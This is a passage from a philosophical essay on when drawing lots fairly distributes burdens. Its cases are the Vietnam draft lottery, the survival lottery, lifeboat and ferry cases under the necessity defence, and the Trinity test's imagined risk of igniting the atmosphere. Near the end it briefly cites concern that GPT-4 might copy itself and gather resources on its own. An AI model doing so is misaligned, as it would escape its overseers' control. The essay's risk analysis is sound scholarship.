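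That dealt with the first complaint. The second came from a growing protest movement against the Vietnam War, which EBSCO's *Draft lottery (1969)* describes alongside the doubts about randomness. Fienberg records that when President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a random system in 1967, he said the main problem still to be solved was which of the available men the army should take. That was the second-order decision, and Johnson presented the first-order decision as already made.

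The draw put the birthdays in order, and officials called men in that order until they reached a cut-off that would give the armed forces enough recruits. The draw could not determine whether to stop at 195 or at 20, or whether to call anyone. If Tukey's method had been used in 1969, a man with number 50 could not have complained that others had a better chance, but he could still have said that nobody should have had to go.

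The government could answer him that the war was necessary, or that elected leaders had the authority to decide whether it was and citizens should accept their decision even when it was wrong. Either might be a good answer, but neither has anything to do with the lottery, since both would have applied equally well under the old system, in which local boards chose the men and called up the poor and black Americans at higher rates.

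A better argument for the lottery is that it could affect the decision to fight. College students had been able to defer service, and once the sons of influential families were in the draw, their parents had more reason to question the war. But a lottery could also make an unnecessary war easier to accept, because people who think the burden is shared fairly may ask fewer questions about why it exists.

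A necessary war may not require a draft. According to Elster, France introduced a system in 1855 that let citizens pay a tax to escape service, and the state used the money to attract volunteers. A state with enough money can do without conscripts. Some burdens that seem indivisible could also be divided at a higher cost. Everyone in an age group could serve for one year, but Elster says it is often more efficient for half of them to serve for two.

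### A fair draw for a needless death

Shirley Jackson's short story "The Lottery" (1948) gives an extreme example of the second complaint. Every June the people of a small New England village choose one of themselves by lot and stone that person to death. Elster thinks the story is powerful because the killing has no apparent point, though an old man mutters that the harvest would suffer without it. There is talk that other villages are giving it up. As far as Elster knows, no real society has combined all the features of Jackson's lottery. People who sacrificed human scapegoats usually chose criminals, the poor or others they found repulsive, and there is no good evidence that they drew lots among the whole population.

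When the draw goes against Tessie Hutchinson's family, she protests that the man in charge didn't give her husband enough time to choose his slip of paper. Kennedy made the same kind of complaint about the capsules, and the villagers could deal with hers by drawing again more slowly. She doesn't mention that the odds are unequal, because the villagers draw first among families and then within the chosen family. In a village of fifty families, someone who lived alone would have a 1 in 50 chance of dying, and a member of a family of five would have a 1 in 250 chance. The villagers could make the chances equal by putting every name in one box. The draw would then be fair by any of the standards that Stone, Broome or Wasserman proposes for treating people equally, but the villagers would still murder someone for no reason.

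If the old man were right about the harvest, the village would be more like a lifeboat, where one death prevents many. Whether the killing is unavoidable therefore depends on a belief that nobody in the village has tested, although they could find out how the harvests went in the places that stopped holding the lottery. Baldwin refused to let sailors judge their own necessity. By the same rule, the villagers who throw the stones would have to prove to someone else that the harvest depended on it.

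### Who belongs in the draw?

Harris, in *The Survival Lottery* (1975), proposes a lottery that would save lives. He imagines that surgeons have perfected organ transplants, and that two patients, Y and Z, are dying. Most people would blame the doctors for letting them die if the hospital had suitable organs that nobody else needed, but would say the doctors had no choice if it had none. Y and Z disagree, because one needs a heart and the other needs lungs, and the doctors could get both by killing one healthy person. To keep the choice impartial, Harris suggests a national lottery that would pick the donor at random whenever one death could save two or more people. Fewer people would die, and the average person could expect to live longer.

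Harris has found a weakness in the idea of an unavoidable burden, because what the doctors can't avoid depends on which options count. Someone will die whatever the doctors do, but the healthy person, whom Harris calls A, will live if they hold no draw.

Many critics have answered that the doctors who kill A must intend A's death, whereas doctors who have no organs can let Y and Z die without wanting them dead. Y and Z may reply that this makes no difference to them, and that A's life isn't worth more than either of theirs. Since A's death would be no worse than Y's or Z's, the objection has to rest on a rule about what doctors may do to people.

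Others have said that it is unfair to die because a lottery picked you. Peter Singer, in *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977), responds that it is just as arbitrary and unfair to die because you have caught a kidney disease. If the only way to prevent four such deaths is to cause one, he sees nothing unfair in causing it. There are also practical objections. People might dread the draw, and they would have less reason to look after themselves if the healthy could lose their lives to save the sick. A defender can reply to the first objection that people already face a greater danger of dying for lack of an organ and mostly don't dread it.

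Singer's reply answers someone who dislikes the randomness, but A objects to being in the draw at all. Everyone in a sinking lifeboat will drown if nobody goes overboard, so each of them has something to gain at that moment from drawing straws. A would be in no danger without Harris's lottery. One could conclude that people belong in a lottery only if they too would be harmed without it.

As a general rule, though, that would exclude too much. A woman picked for jury service would have been comfortable at home. She belongs in the pool because she shares the benefit of having courts, and a day or two in a jury box is a small burden. Harris can also say that A shares the benefit of the lottery, since he might need a heart himself one day, but A loses his life. The burden on conscripted soldiers falls somewhere in between, which may be why people disagree about conscription much more than about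 juries.

Even people in the same danger may not belong in the same draw. Baldwin kept the captain and the necessary sailors out of it. Elster discusses a puzzle by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg that extends the point. One of three people must leave a boat or all will die. The captain has to stay because only he can navigate. If an old man with a broken shoulder goes, the other two have an 80% chance of surviving, but if a strong young man goes, the chance is 50%. The second-order decision about who leaves changes the size of the burden, so nobody can settle the two separately. Kohlberg wanted the captain to draw straws between the two men. Elster corrects Kohlberg's arithmetic. The old man would have a 25% chance of living, since he has to win the draw and then survive, and the young man would have 40%.

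The captain would have to weight the draw to give the two men equal chances of surviving. If the old man stays with probability *q*, he lives with probability 0.5*q* and the young man lives with probability 0.8(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 8/13, which gives each man about a 31% chance. Elster doubts that such a lottery is right, because he doesn't think an expected benefit is a good in itself. Anyone who agrees with him will send the old man overboard. Using the lottery to treat the two men equally means accepting worse odds for the people in the boat.

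### Degrees of avoidability

Most of the cases people argue about fall between the longboat at its worst and Jackson's village. At the longboat end, nobody who is deciding can prevent the burden, so the case for lots is strongest, provided the people in the draw have equal claims and are there for a good reason. The loser can't reasonably complain that someone had to lose or, if the draw was fair, that it was her. But a burden is usually unavoidable only for certain people at a certain time. A doctor with one ventilator in 2020 couldn't prevent the burden, but the state could have in 2015.

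When people could avoid the burden at great cost, they may still have good reason to draw lots, but the loser can ask why the others didn't pay to spare her. The answer depends on who would have paid and how much. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has one kidney machine too few, and another would cost $100,000. If the residents draw lots among the patients because they don't want to pay $10 each, the patient who loses has a serious complaint. If the only available money is already paying for the treatment of five other patients, her complaint is much weaker, because those five have claims as well. The fairness of the draw doesn't affect the strength of her complaint in either case.

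Similarly, a country can nearly always avoid a war by surrendering, though it may have to give up a great deal. A draft to resist an invader who means to kill or enslave the population is close to the lifeboat case. A draft for a war that the country could end by accepting an embarrassment is closer to the case of the town that won't pay for the machine. Reasonable people will disagree about many wars, and if a conscript objects that his government has misjudged what it would have to give up for peace, officials can't answer him by showing that the lottery was fair.

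When people could easily avoid a burden, they should, and giving everyone an equal chance of bearing it doesn't excuse them if they don't. A fair lottery still has a small use for someone who can't prevent the burden and has to help decide who bears it. An official who thinks a war is pointless but has to run its draft should mix the capsules properly. Otherwise some of the men he sends will have a complaint about the unfair draw as well as about being sent to the war.

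## What if the person who draws the lots caused the emergency?

Suppose a ferry captain has an open boat that can safely carry ten people, including him. He sells ten tickets instead of nine, because he wants the extra fare and the sea looks calm. He knows an overloaded boat can sink, but the passengers don't know this one is overloaded. An hour out, the wind picks up and waves start coming over the side. With eleven people aboard the boat will sink in minutes, and with ten it will stay afloat. Nobody could survive long in the cold water, and any of the passengers could steer the boat to shore. The captain admits what he has done, cuts eleven straws and holds an honest draw that includes him. A schoolteacher gets the short straw. She refuses to jump, so he pushes her in, and the other ten get home.

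The burden was unavoidable when the captain cut the straws, but an hour earlier he could have avoided it by leaving one passenger on the quay. Nobody in the *William Brown* case blamed Alexander Holmes for the collision with the iceberg, but this captain has to answer for causing the emergency as well as for what he did during it.

### The defence of necessity

A defendant who pleads necessity admits to breaking the law but argues that obeying it would have done more harm. Legal scholars most often discuss the version in section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), it has three requirements. The defendant must believe that his conduct is necessary to avoid harm to himself or someone else. The harm he avoids must be greater than the harm that the law he breaks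 is meant to prevent, and a judge or jury decides whether it is. The legislature must not have plainly intended to rule the defence out.

Hawaii adopted the section almost word for word. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils*, the official commentary printed with the statute, applies it to a crew who throw passengers out of an overloaded boat that would otherwise sink. The commentary assumes that every life has equal value, so it counts in the crew's favour if they save more people than they kill. It also allows them to act on a high probability of disaster, since they can't know whether a rescue ship is about to appear. This is more generous to the crew than Justice Baldwin's instructions in the Holmes case, and under it a captain who saves ten people by drowning one seems to have an easy case.

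However, under subsection (2) of the Code's section, anyone who was reckless or negligent in causing the emergency, or in judging what it required, loses the defence against any charge for which that fault is enough to convict. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent one should have known about it. The captain knew about the risk, so a jury could convict him of manslaughter, which the Code defines mainly as reckless killing. He would still have a defence to a charge of intentional murder. If he had honestly miscounted his passengers, the most serious charge left would be negligent homicide.

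New York's statute, the New York State Senate's *Justification; generally*, is stricter and requires the emergency to have arisen "through no fault of the actor". The captain would lose the defence entirely and could be convicted of an intentional killing. A captain who had merely miscounted might also lose the defence.

DeGirolami's *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* (2009) found that New York's rule was the most common among the American states that had dealt with the question. Six states followed the Code, and many had never addressed the point. Colorado went further than New York and denied the defence to anyone whose conduct had caused the emergency, even blamelessly. No state that had considered the matter allowed the defence to someone who created the emergency on purpose. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* found that most states had not enacted any necessity defence, though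 courts in many of them recognise one, and concluded that the Code's version is bad law almost everywhere. Under New York's rule, it would matter a great deal whether AI developers who say that a race forces them to take risks had helped to create that race.

### Judging the push and the overloading

In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), the legal scholar Paul Robinson argues that both rules are wrong to take the defence away. He imagines a camper whose van has a defective muffler. A spark from the muffler starts a forest fire that threatens a town, and the camper burns a farmer's field as a firebreak to save the town. If the rule is that he must not have been "at fault", it is unclear whether he loses the defence for being careless about the muffler, the spark, the fire or the danger to the town. The captain's case has the same ambiguity, since someone can be careless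 about how many people are in a boat without realising that one of them might die.

Robinson also thinks it perverse to punish the camper for burning the field. Once the forest is on fire, everyone should want the nearest person to make a firebreak, even if that person started the fire. If the camper has no defence, he has less reason to make one, and a farmer who cares more about his crop than about the town may lawfully stop him. If the camper and someone who hadn't started the forest fire burned the field together, only the camper would be committing arson.

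Robinson would therefore let the camper keep his defence for burning the field but punish him for causing the forest fire, according to what he knew and intended when he caused it. If he started the forest fire so that he could burn an enemy's farm, he is guilty of intentionally burning the farm. If he was only aware that he might have to burn the farm, he is guilty of recklessly burning it.

On Robinson's view, the captain acted lawfully when he pushed the teacher, and so did any passenger who helped him. The captain is guilty of reckless homicide because he sold the tenth ticket knowing that it endangered people's lives. He would be just as guilty if one of the passengers had held the draw and done the pushing. The Code also leads to a manslaughter conviction, but the results could differ if the captain knew he was overloading the boat and thought the only risk was wet luggage. A prosecutor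 could argue under the Code that he was reckless in bringing about the situation. Robinson would look at what he knew about the danger to life, and would convict him of negligent homicide at most.

DeGirolami defends a modified version of the traditional bar. He argues that calling an act justified means approving of it, and that people have to earn this approval. He adapts a case he argued as a prosecutor in Massachusetts. A drunk man, Joe, drives his girlfriend Jane to hospital because her head is bleeding, and pleads necessity when the state charges him with drunk driving. Jane says he stabbed her with a broken bottle, and Joe says he bumped into her by accident. The drive may have saved her life either way, but whether it was justified seems to depend partly on who is telling the truth. DeGirolami thinks a drunk friend who turned up after the stabbing and drove her instead would have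 a better claim to the defence than Joe. He therefore sees nothing odd in treating two people differently for the same act.

He would presume that people have no defence if they directly caused the emergency by committing a crime deliberately, knowingly or recklessly. Negligence would not count against them, because a negligent person hasn't consciously chosen to do wrong. A defendant could overcome the presumption by showing that the harm avoided was clearly and substantially greater than the harm done.

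If overloading a ferry is a crime where the captain sails, the presumption applies to him. He could reply that he saved ten lives by sacrificing one. A jury might well accept this, and he would then keep his defence for the push, as Robinson wants. If they rejected it, he would be guilty of intentional killing, though his real wrong was risking people's lives for a fare. DeGirolami's exception makes that conviction unlikely, but DeGirolami has no good answer to the complaint that it would be for the wrong crime.

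The philosopher of law Larry Alexander sees no puzzle here, because he judges people separately at each time they act, so doing the right thing later doesn't cancel an earlier wrong. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2013) describes a woman called Alice who hates a farmer, Ben, and wants to flood his farm. She blows up a dam by remote control while standing beside a valve that can divert the river onto the farm. If she doesn't turn the valve, the water will destroy a town. Turning it is the right thing to do, and Alice arguably has a duty to do it because she put the town in danger. She is still guilty of maliciously flooding the farm, because that was her purpose when she set off the dynamite.

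Alexander and Robinson would say much the same about the captain, except about luck. Alexander holds that outcomes make no difference to culpability, so a captain who overloads his boat in the same way and brings everyone home safely is as culpable as the one who drowned the teacher. On Robinson's approach, the captain who brought everyone home would have no homicide to be punished for.

Alexander's method suits this case best because it lets us approve of the draw and still blame the captain for the danger. Once the boat was sinking, a draw was far better than letting eleven people drown or pushing out whoever sat nearest. Because the captain had caused the danger, he had a duty to do something of the kind and deserves little credit for it. The teacher's husband can accept that the draw was honest and still blame the captain for her death. DeGirolami is right that it would be strange to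 applaud the captain, but a court can refuse to applaud him without calling the push a crime.

### Should the captain have held a straw?

None of this settles whether the captain should have been in the draw. Stone's rule allows a lottery only among people with equally strong claims. If only need counts, the captain's claim is as strong as anyone's, since he will drown as surely as the others. But causing the emergency may have weakened his claim.

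The case for sending him first is that there would be no burden without him. He took the risk knowingly and for money, and the passengers didn't know about it. Philosophers have a similar idea about self-defence, that a person can become *liable* to be killed, meaning that killing him does not wrong him. The abstract of *Duty and Liability* (2012) sets out the conditions proposed by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. The person must be responsible for creating a threat that would wrongfully harm someone, and killing him must be necessary and proportionate.

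The captain is clearly responsible, but it's less obvious that his death is necessary, because pushing out the teacher would save the boat just as well. However, an option that moves the harm onto an innocent person doesn't count as an alternative. If someone shoots at you, you might survive by pulling a bystander in front of you, but few people would think this makes it unnecessary to shoot back.

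Responsibility also distinguishes the captain from the passengers, while merely being dangerous does not. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan discusses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's case in which a villain pushes a man off a cliff. The man will land on you and kill you unless you impale him on your umbrella. Most people think you may do it, though he has done nothing wrong. But the danger a person poses doesn't help us choose among the people in the boat, because each person's weight endangers all the others. The last passenger to board is no more to blame than the first. Alexander's discussion of people who provoke attacks also points towards the captain, because he thinks a bystander who can save only one side should save the less culpable.

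The case for equal claims begins with compassion. DeGirolami quotes the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who asked whether we should let a man starve because he had been extravagant or careless, and thought we also owe compassion to people who cause their own misery. This is a good reason to feed the man, but it doesn't show that someone else should starve instead of him, and in the boat another person dies if the captain keeps his place.

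The passengers needn't be punishing the man who sold the ticket if they choose him to die. Killing him for selling a ticket may also seem monstrous, since no court would impose the death penalty for that. But if the boat could carry eleven after all, they would have no right to touch him, however angry they were. They have to decide only whether an unavoidable death should fall on the person who made it unavoidable or on someone else.

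A better argument for putting the captain in the draw is that frightened people in a sinking boat are poor judges of guilt. If he hadn't confessed, he might have said that the owner ordered him to sail full, that a passenger bribed him for the last place, or that a leak, not the load, was the trouble. Passengers who stand to live if the captain is guilty are no more impartial than the sailors whose judgment Baldwin refused to trust, and drawing straws keeps that bias out of the choice. The people aboard may therefore have to treat the captain's claim to be saved as equal to theirs because they can't establish otherwise, though this doesn't show that it is equal.

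A captain who expects to go overboard first may hide the danger until it is too late to draw lots. This resembles Robinson's worry that the camper won't make the firebreak. But if the captain had expected to go first before they sailed, he might have left the tenth passenger behind.

Another worry is that if fault weakens the captain's claim to a place, it may also weaken a heavy drinker's claim to a liver. The cases differ, since there were already too few livers before the drinker needed one, whereas the captain's passengers would have been safe without him. The drinker is also unlikely to have gambled with anyone else's life for profit. Still, his drinking adds one more person who needs a liver, so the difference is partly one of degree.

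If all eleven claims are equal, everyone has a 1 in 11 chance of drowning, or about 9%. If the captain's claim is weaker, he goes overboard without a draw under Stone's priority test. An honest draw among all eleven would then be unfair to the ten passengers, because it would expose them to a risk that should have been his. If two people had to go, the captain would be one of them and the passengers would draw for the other, so each passenger would have a 10% chance of drowning. If the captain were in the draw on equal terms, each passenger's chance would be 2 in 11, or about 18%.

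John Broome's idea of matching chances to the strength of claims suggests a compromise in which the captain draws two of the twelve straws. He would then have a 1 in 6 chance of drowning, and each passenger would have a 1 in 12 chance. This barely helps the passengers, and nobody could explain why he should draw two straws rather than five.

DeGirolami's line between recklessness and negligence works better here than in his own theory of the defence. A captain who knowingly risked his passengers' lives, and admits it, should be chosen without a draw. As far as fault is concerned, one who miscounted in the fog should draw lots with everyone else. (Baldwin thought sailors have a duty to be sacrificed before passengers even when they are blameless.) If nobody can tell which he did, the draw is the safer choice.

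Someone could accept this without agreeing that the captain's life has become less worth saving, or even that his claim to a place is weaker. He may have as strong a claim as anyone and also owe the passengers something they don't owe him, because he put them in danger. In that case he should have jumped before anyone cut the straws. The draw would have met Stone's requirement of equal claims but still been unfair to the teacher.

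## Does an equal chance make a risk fair when nobody needed to bear it?

Somebody on board had to drown by the time the ferry captain cut his straws, but none of the ten people at supper had to die when the stranger next door got ready to start his machine. The stranger can point out that he gave all ten the same odds as the draw in the first lifeboat. How much that matters depends on what each group of ten would have faced if no one had acted.

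### The same odds from opposite directions

If the people in the lifeboat do nothing, all ten will drown. Drawing straws cuts each person's probability of dying from 1 to 0.1 and the expected number of deaths from ten to one. If the stranger leaves his machine off, it kills nobody. Switching it on raises each neighbour's probability of dying from 0 to 0.1 and the expected number of deaths from zero to one.

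| | Lifeboat | House |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying if nobody acts | 1 | 0 |
| Each person's chance after the draw or the switch | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected deaths if nobody acts | 10 | 0 |
| Expected deaths after the draw or the switch | 1 | 1 |
| Possible death tolls after the draw or the switch | exactly 1 | 0 or 10 |

The draw gives each person in the boat, who would otherwise die, a nine in ten chance of surviving, while the switch exposes people who were safe to a one in ten chance of death. Comparing only the chances and expected deaths after the act misses this difference, because they are the same in both cases. Even a selfish passenger would ask for the draw before knowing which straw was his, but nobody at supper has a reason to ask for the switch unless the machine will bring them something worth the risk.

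The difference is just as large after the event. The woman who drew the short straw would have drowned within the hour anyway, so losing the draw shortened her life by an hour at most. If the machine explodes, the people at supper lose all the years they would otherwise have had.

### Equal risks and smaller risks

Philosophers who write about sharing risks have pointed out that danger differs from a cake, which people want to be large as well as fairly divided. People want danger to be shared fairly, but they also want less of it, and those two aims can conflict.

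Suppose the wall between the workshop and the dining room is solid except for a thin patch behind one chair, so that an explosion would kill only the woman sitting there. She has a 10% chance of dying, the other nine have none, and the expected number of deaths is 0.1. She may well ask why it should be her. The stranger could respond by knocking down the wall. All ten would then face the same 10% risk, and the expected number of deaths would rise to one. He would have made the risks equal by endangering nine more people, without making the woman any safer.

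There are better ways to treat them alike. The ten could draw lots for the chair, which would give each of them a 1% chance of dying and keep the expected number of deaths at 0.1. Or the stranger could leave the machine off, and everyone's chance would be zero. Knocking down the wall, drawing lots and leaving the machine off all give equal chances, so he needs another reason to choose between them, and the number of people he can expect to kill is one.

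In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal goes further and argues that fairness applies only to what actually happens to people, and that equalising their prospects has no worth in itself. If he is right, the stranger's even odds do nothing to make the risk fair. But one can agree with Eyal's opponents, who include the economist Peter Diamond and John Broome, and still reject the stranger's defence, because the equal chances in the house cause one extra death on average, while tossing a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney causes none.

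Some philosophers therefore propose to judge a risky activity in two steps, the first of which the stranger skipped. They first ask whether anyone should be doing it, given how much danger it brings and where the danger falls. They go on to the second step only if the answer is yes, and then try to even things out, through consent, precautions and compensation, for people who would still bear more than their share.

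Spreading a risk more equally can also make things worse, even when the expected number of deaths stays the same. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Ralph Keeney proved that anyone who prefers a more equal spread of individual risks must also be willing to gamble on the total number of deaths. For example, a plan that is certain to kill one particular person and a plan that gives each of ten people an independent 10% risk both have an expected toll of one death. The second plan spreads the risk more equally, but it could kill more than one person. It has a 35% chance of no deaths, a 39% chance of one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

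Keeney assumed that the risks were independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends his result to linked risks, and derives the conditions under which more equality and more correlation between two risks make a situation more catastrophic. The stranger's machine is the extreme case because it links all ten risks completely, with a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that everyone does.

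It is also as equal as a risk can be. The ten have the same chances beforehand and the same fate afterwards, whereas even the fairest draw in the boat leaves nine people alive and one dead. But if equality were enough to make a risk fair, a bomb that would unfairly kill one person could be made fair by making it big enough to kill everybody. A shared fate can have some value. Soldiers who have to cross dangerous ground might choose to go together, because death may be easier to face in company. But the soldiers have to cross the ground, and nobody at the supper needed to face any risk.

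### Reasons that have not run out

Stone's case for drawing lots fits the boat because there are no reasons left for choosing one passenger over another. The stranger is deciding whether to throw a switch, not choosing among his neighbours, and he has plenty of reasons to consider. The people next door might die, but the product might be useful. He could also inspect the casting, take the machine to an empty field, wait until the neighbours go out, or ask them.

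Stone tells people to use lots only as far as they need to keep reasons out of a choice, and there is no such need here. If the stranger couldn't decide whether to start the machine and tossed a coin, the toss would have the sanitizing effect that Stone values in a lottery, because it would keep out greed and any grudge against the neighbours. But it would also keep out the fact that ten people might die, which is what he most needs to think about.

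The machine's one in ten chance of exploding is a fault he has failed to remove. It doesn't settle any choice among people, though he might say the machine is itself the lottery, since chance decides whether it explodes.

A more careful stranger might claim that the reasons for and against starting the machine are perfectly balanced, perhaps because experts disagree about the danger and the product could be very valuable. Even then, he can wait, unlike the people in the boat, who will all drown if they put off their decision until they know more. Waiting would lose him an evening's work, and he may learn whether the casting has a crack.

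### "You could easily have won"

Spiekermann thinks that whoever runs a lottery owes the loser a reason to accept the result. In his view, the best reason is that the odds were fair and she could easily have won. He holds that this reason has to be true, and that in some lotteries with fair odds it is false because the loser could not easily have won.

Suppose two people, Y and Z, have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. If an allocator tosses a coin and Z loses, a slightly different throw would have made Z the winner. Now suppose the allocator uses an old lottery instead. Dutch universities used to allocate places on some oversubscribed courses by lot. Spiekermann imagines that every applicant received a number, which determined, for example, whether a psychology student went to Amsterdam or Groningen. Twenty-five years later, when Y and Z are both 50, the allocator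 looks up their numbers and gives the good to whoever had the lower one.

Everybody has forgotten the numbers, so the odds are as even as the coin's. Z had a high number and loses. If the allocator tells him that he could easily have won, Z can reply that with a low number he would have gone to a different city, made other friends and led another life. Someone with his name and genes might have won, but that man would have been rather different from the Z now asking for a reason.

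Spiekermann draws four requirements from cases like these.

- *Identity preservation*: the loser must have been able to win as the same person. A lottery that favours whoever was conceived on an even date fails this, because conception on another day would almost certainly have produced a different child.
- *Easy reversal*: a small change must have been enough to swap the winner and the loser.
- *Psychological similarity*: the person who would have won must be much like the loser as she is now. The university numbers do badly here.
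- *Symmetry*: the reason must be equally good whichever of them loses. If the allocator looks only at Y's date of conception, Z could have won or lost while remaining himself, and Y could not.

He gives two grounds for caring about this. One is respect: he compares the user of the old numbers to a man who tells his former partner, a political activist, that they would have been happy together without her politics. The other is that Z hoped to win and then learns that the matter was settled decades ago. Elster thinks that one random event anywhere in the chain is enough for fairness, however early it comes. Spiekermann agrees that it makes the outcome random but thinks a loser can ask for more than randomness. That seems right if the allocator has a coin to flip. If she doesn't, using the old numbers is still far better than choosing Y because she likes him.

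Spiekermann also applies the theory to vaccination programmes. Applying it to a risk in which everyone shares one fate is an inference from his theory, not his own claim. He changes his vaccine example so that the victims survive and can ask for reasons, and the same change helps here. Suppose the stranger's machine would blind the ten people at supper instead of killing them, and that it explodes.

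To test a lottery, Spiekermann imagines the same lottery, properly run, with the winner and the loser swapped. The woman with the short straw can imagine a draw in which any one of the other nine picked it. The people at supper can't imagine such a swap, because the machine blinds all of them or none, so there is never a winner among them to swap with a loser. The stranger can't tell them that somebody had to lose. He can only tell them that it might not have happened, which is small consolation because they would only have kept the eyesight they had when they sat down.

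Even "it might not have happened" may be false. It is true if the explosion depended on a chance spark, or on which casting he happened to take from a shelf of mostly sound ones. But suppose the design was faulty, so that every machine of that kind explodes, and "one in ten" was only his estimate of the chance that he had got the design wrong. Then the ten had no chance of keeping their sight once he decided to start the machine.

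The stranger might answer that the lack of a winner counts in his favour, because nobody at the table did better at anyone else's expense. Rowe (2019), in *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off*, offers some support for this by arguing that a particular complaint of unfairness arises only from risks that let some people gain only if others lose. The ten have no such complaint against one another, and they may have none against the stranger if he profits only when the machine runs safely and they lose nothing. But escaping this complaint does little for him, because the blinded people's complaint is that he blinded them by doing something he could have left undone, not that somebody else fared better.

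### The first atomic explosion

In 1942 physicists had to consider a risk of this kind to the whole world. Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that might set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told the story in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the laboratory's director, was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.

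A fusion fire can spread through air only if each new region produces energy faster than it loses it, and very hot air loses energy quickly as radiation. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin used very generous estimates of how hot the bomb would get and still found no danger. They concluded in their 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that at any temperature the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

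Compton's part in the story became widely known in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with him. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been calculated at more than about three in a million, and the result was slightly lower. Bethe replied in the 1970s that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. An article in Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her. Kent also thinks no proper calculation could have produced it. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up.

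Kent multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives an expected toll of about 7,000. He argues that the death of *N* people is at least *N* times as bad as the death of one. On that view, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, and anyone who would refuse the certain deaths should also refuse the risk.

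Compton might have approved a test that was certain to kill 7,000 people, drawn by a perfect lottery from the world's population, in a war whose leaders accepted much larger death tolls. But he would have had to justify it by the bomb's purpose, because the fairness of the draw would not have mattered to a farmer in neutral Switzerland whose name came up. Similarly, if the stranger's machine were certain to kill exactly one of the ten people at supper, chosen by a perfect lottery, hardly anyone would let him start it. By Kent's argument, a one in ten chance of killing them all is no better.

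Compton told Buck that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending the human race. He was arguing about whether to take the risk at all, which was the right question, and not about whether everyone would share it equally. Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, insisted on 16 July because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the weapon worked.

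According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets shortly before the explosion on whether it would destroy the world. Groves was annoyed, but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. The joke works because nobody who bet on the end of the world could have collected.

Whether a bomb can set fire to the air depends on the laws of nature, so everybody was either safe or doomed before the countdown began. If those laws had allowed it, nobody could have said that the result might easily have gone the other way. The figure of three in a million is like the stranger's estimate of the chance that he got his design wrong, because it can only measure somebody's ignorance. It didn't give anybody a chance in the way that a coin toss does.

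Häggström sees the Trinity test as the one striking precedent for choosing to risk everything. He says that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but that the people in charge did not know this. He notes that Konopinski and his colleagues ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. But the report dates from the year after the test, so it is weak evidence of what anyone believed beforehand. Bethe said he had been completely certain, and had worried only that the bomb wouldn't go off. He also said that Compton had never seen the calculations. So some of the people involved had good grounds for thinking there was no risk, while Compton may have believed that the project was taking a small risk of ending all life on Earth.

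Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that more research was needed, and then released it. The wording is similar, but the physicists had a stronger case. They could compare two rates of energy and show which was larger, and nobody has a calculation like that for what an AI model will do.

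The imaginary danger at Trinity would have affected everyone equally, but the real danger, fallout, did not. Officials had tried to map every household near the site but did not find the Ratliffs, a couple living with their young grandson about 20 miles away, until the day after the test. Rain had washed fallout into their drinking water, and the family's dogs later developed raw, bleeding paws. Louis Hempelmann, a project doctor, estimated that the Ratliffs received 49.4 roentgens of radiation over six weeks. That was below the limit of 75 over two weeks that he and two colleagues had set, but the safety plan advised that nobody working on the project should willingly take more than 5 at one exposure. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2020 that it could not firmly estimate how many cancers the fallout had caused.

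### Favouritism and the stake of the person who decides

The Ratliffs' story is the best argument for sharing a risk equally. Someone who can put a danger wherever he likes may put it where his friends don't live, or where nobody will complain. There was good reason to test the bomb in a thinly populated desert, where fewer people were in the way, but those who lived there bore a burden that the people who chose the site mostly escaped. When a risk falls on everyone equally, the person who creates it can't spare himself or his friends by shifting it onto others. If the stranger had moved his machine from his own street to a poorer one, the people there would have had a complaint that his actual neighbours lack.

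An equal risk also falls on the person who creates it. Suppose the stranger starts his machine on a timer and then joins the ten next door for supper. He now has as much reason as anyone to check the casting for cracks, and his presence is evidence that he believes his own estimate. More than 400 official spectators watched the Trinity test, and Oppenheimer and Fermi were in a control bunker about six miles from the bomb. People who privately expected the bomb to ignite the atmosphere probably wouldn't have spent the evening joking about bets on it, though their confidence doesn't prove they were right.

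These advantages matter when there is another good reason to run a risk. A town that has to have a chemical plant should not put it next to the poorest houses merely because the owners live elsewhere. But these advantages are not a reason to build the plant, and sharing the danger does less to make the person in charge careful than one might expect.

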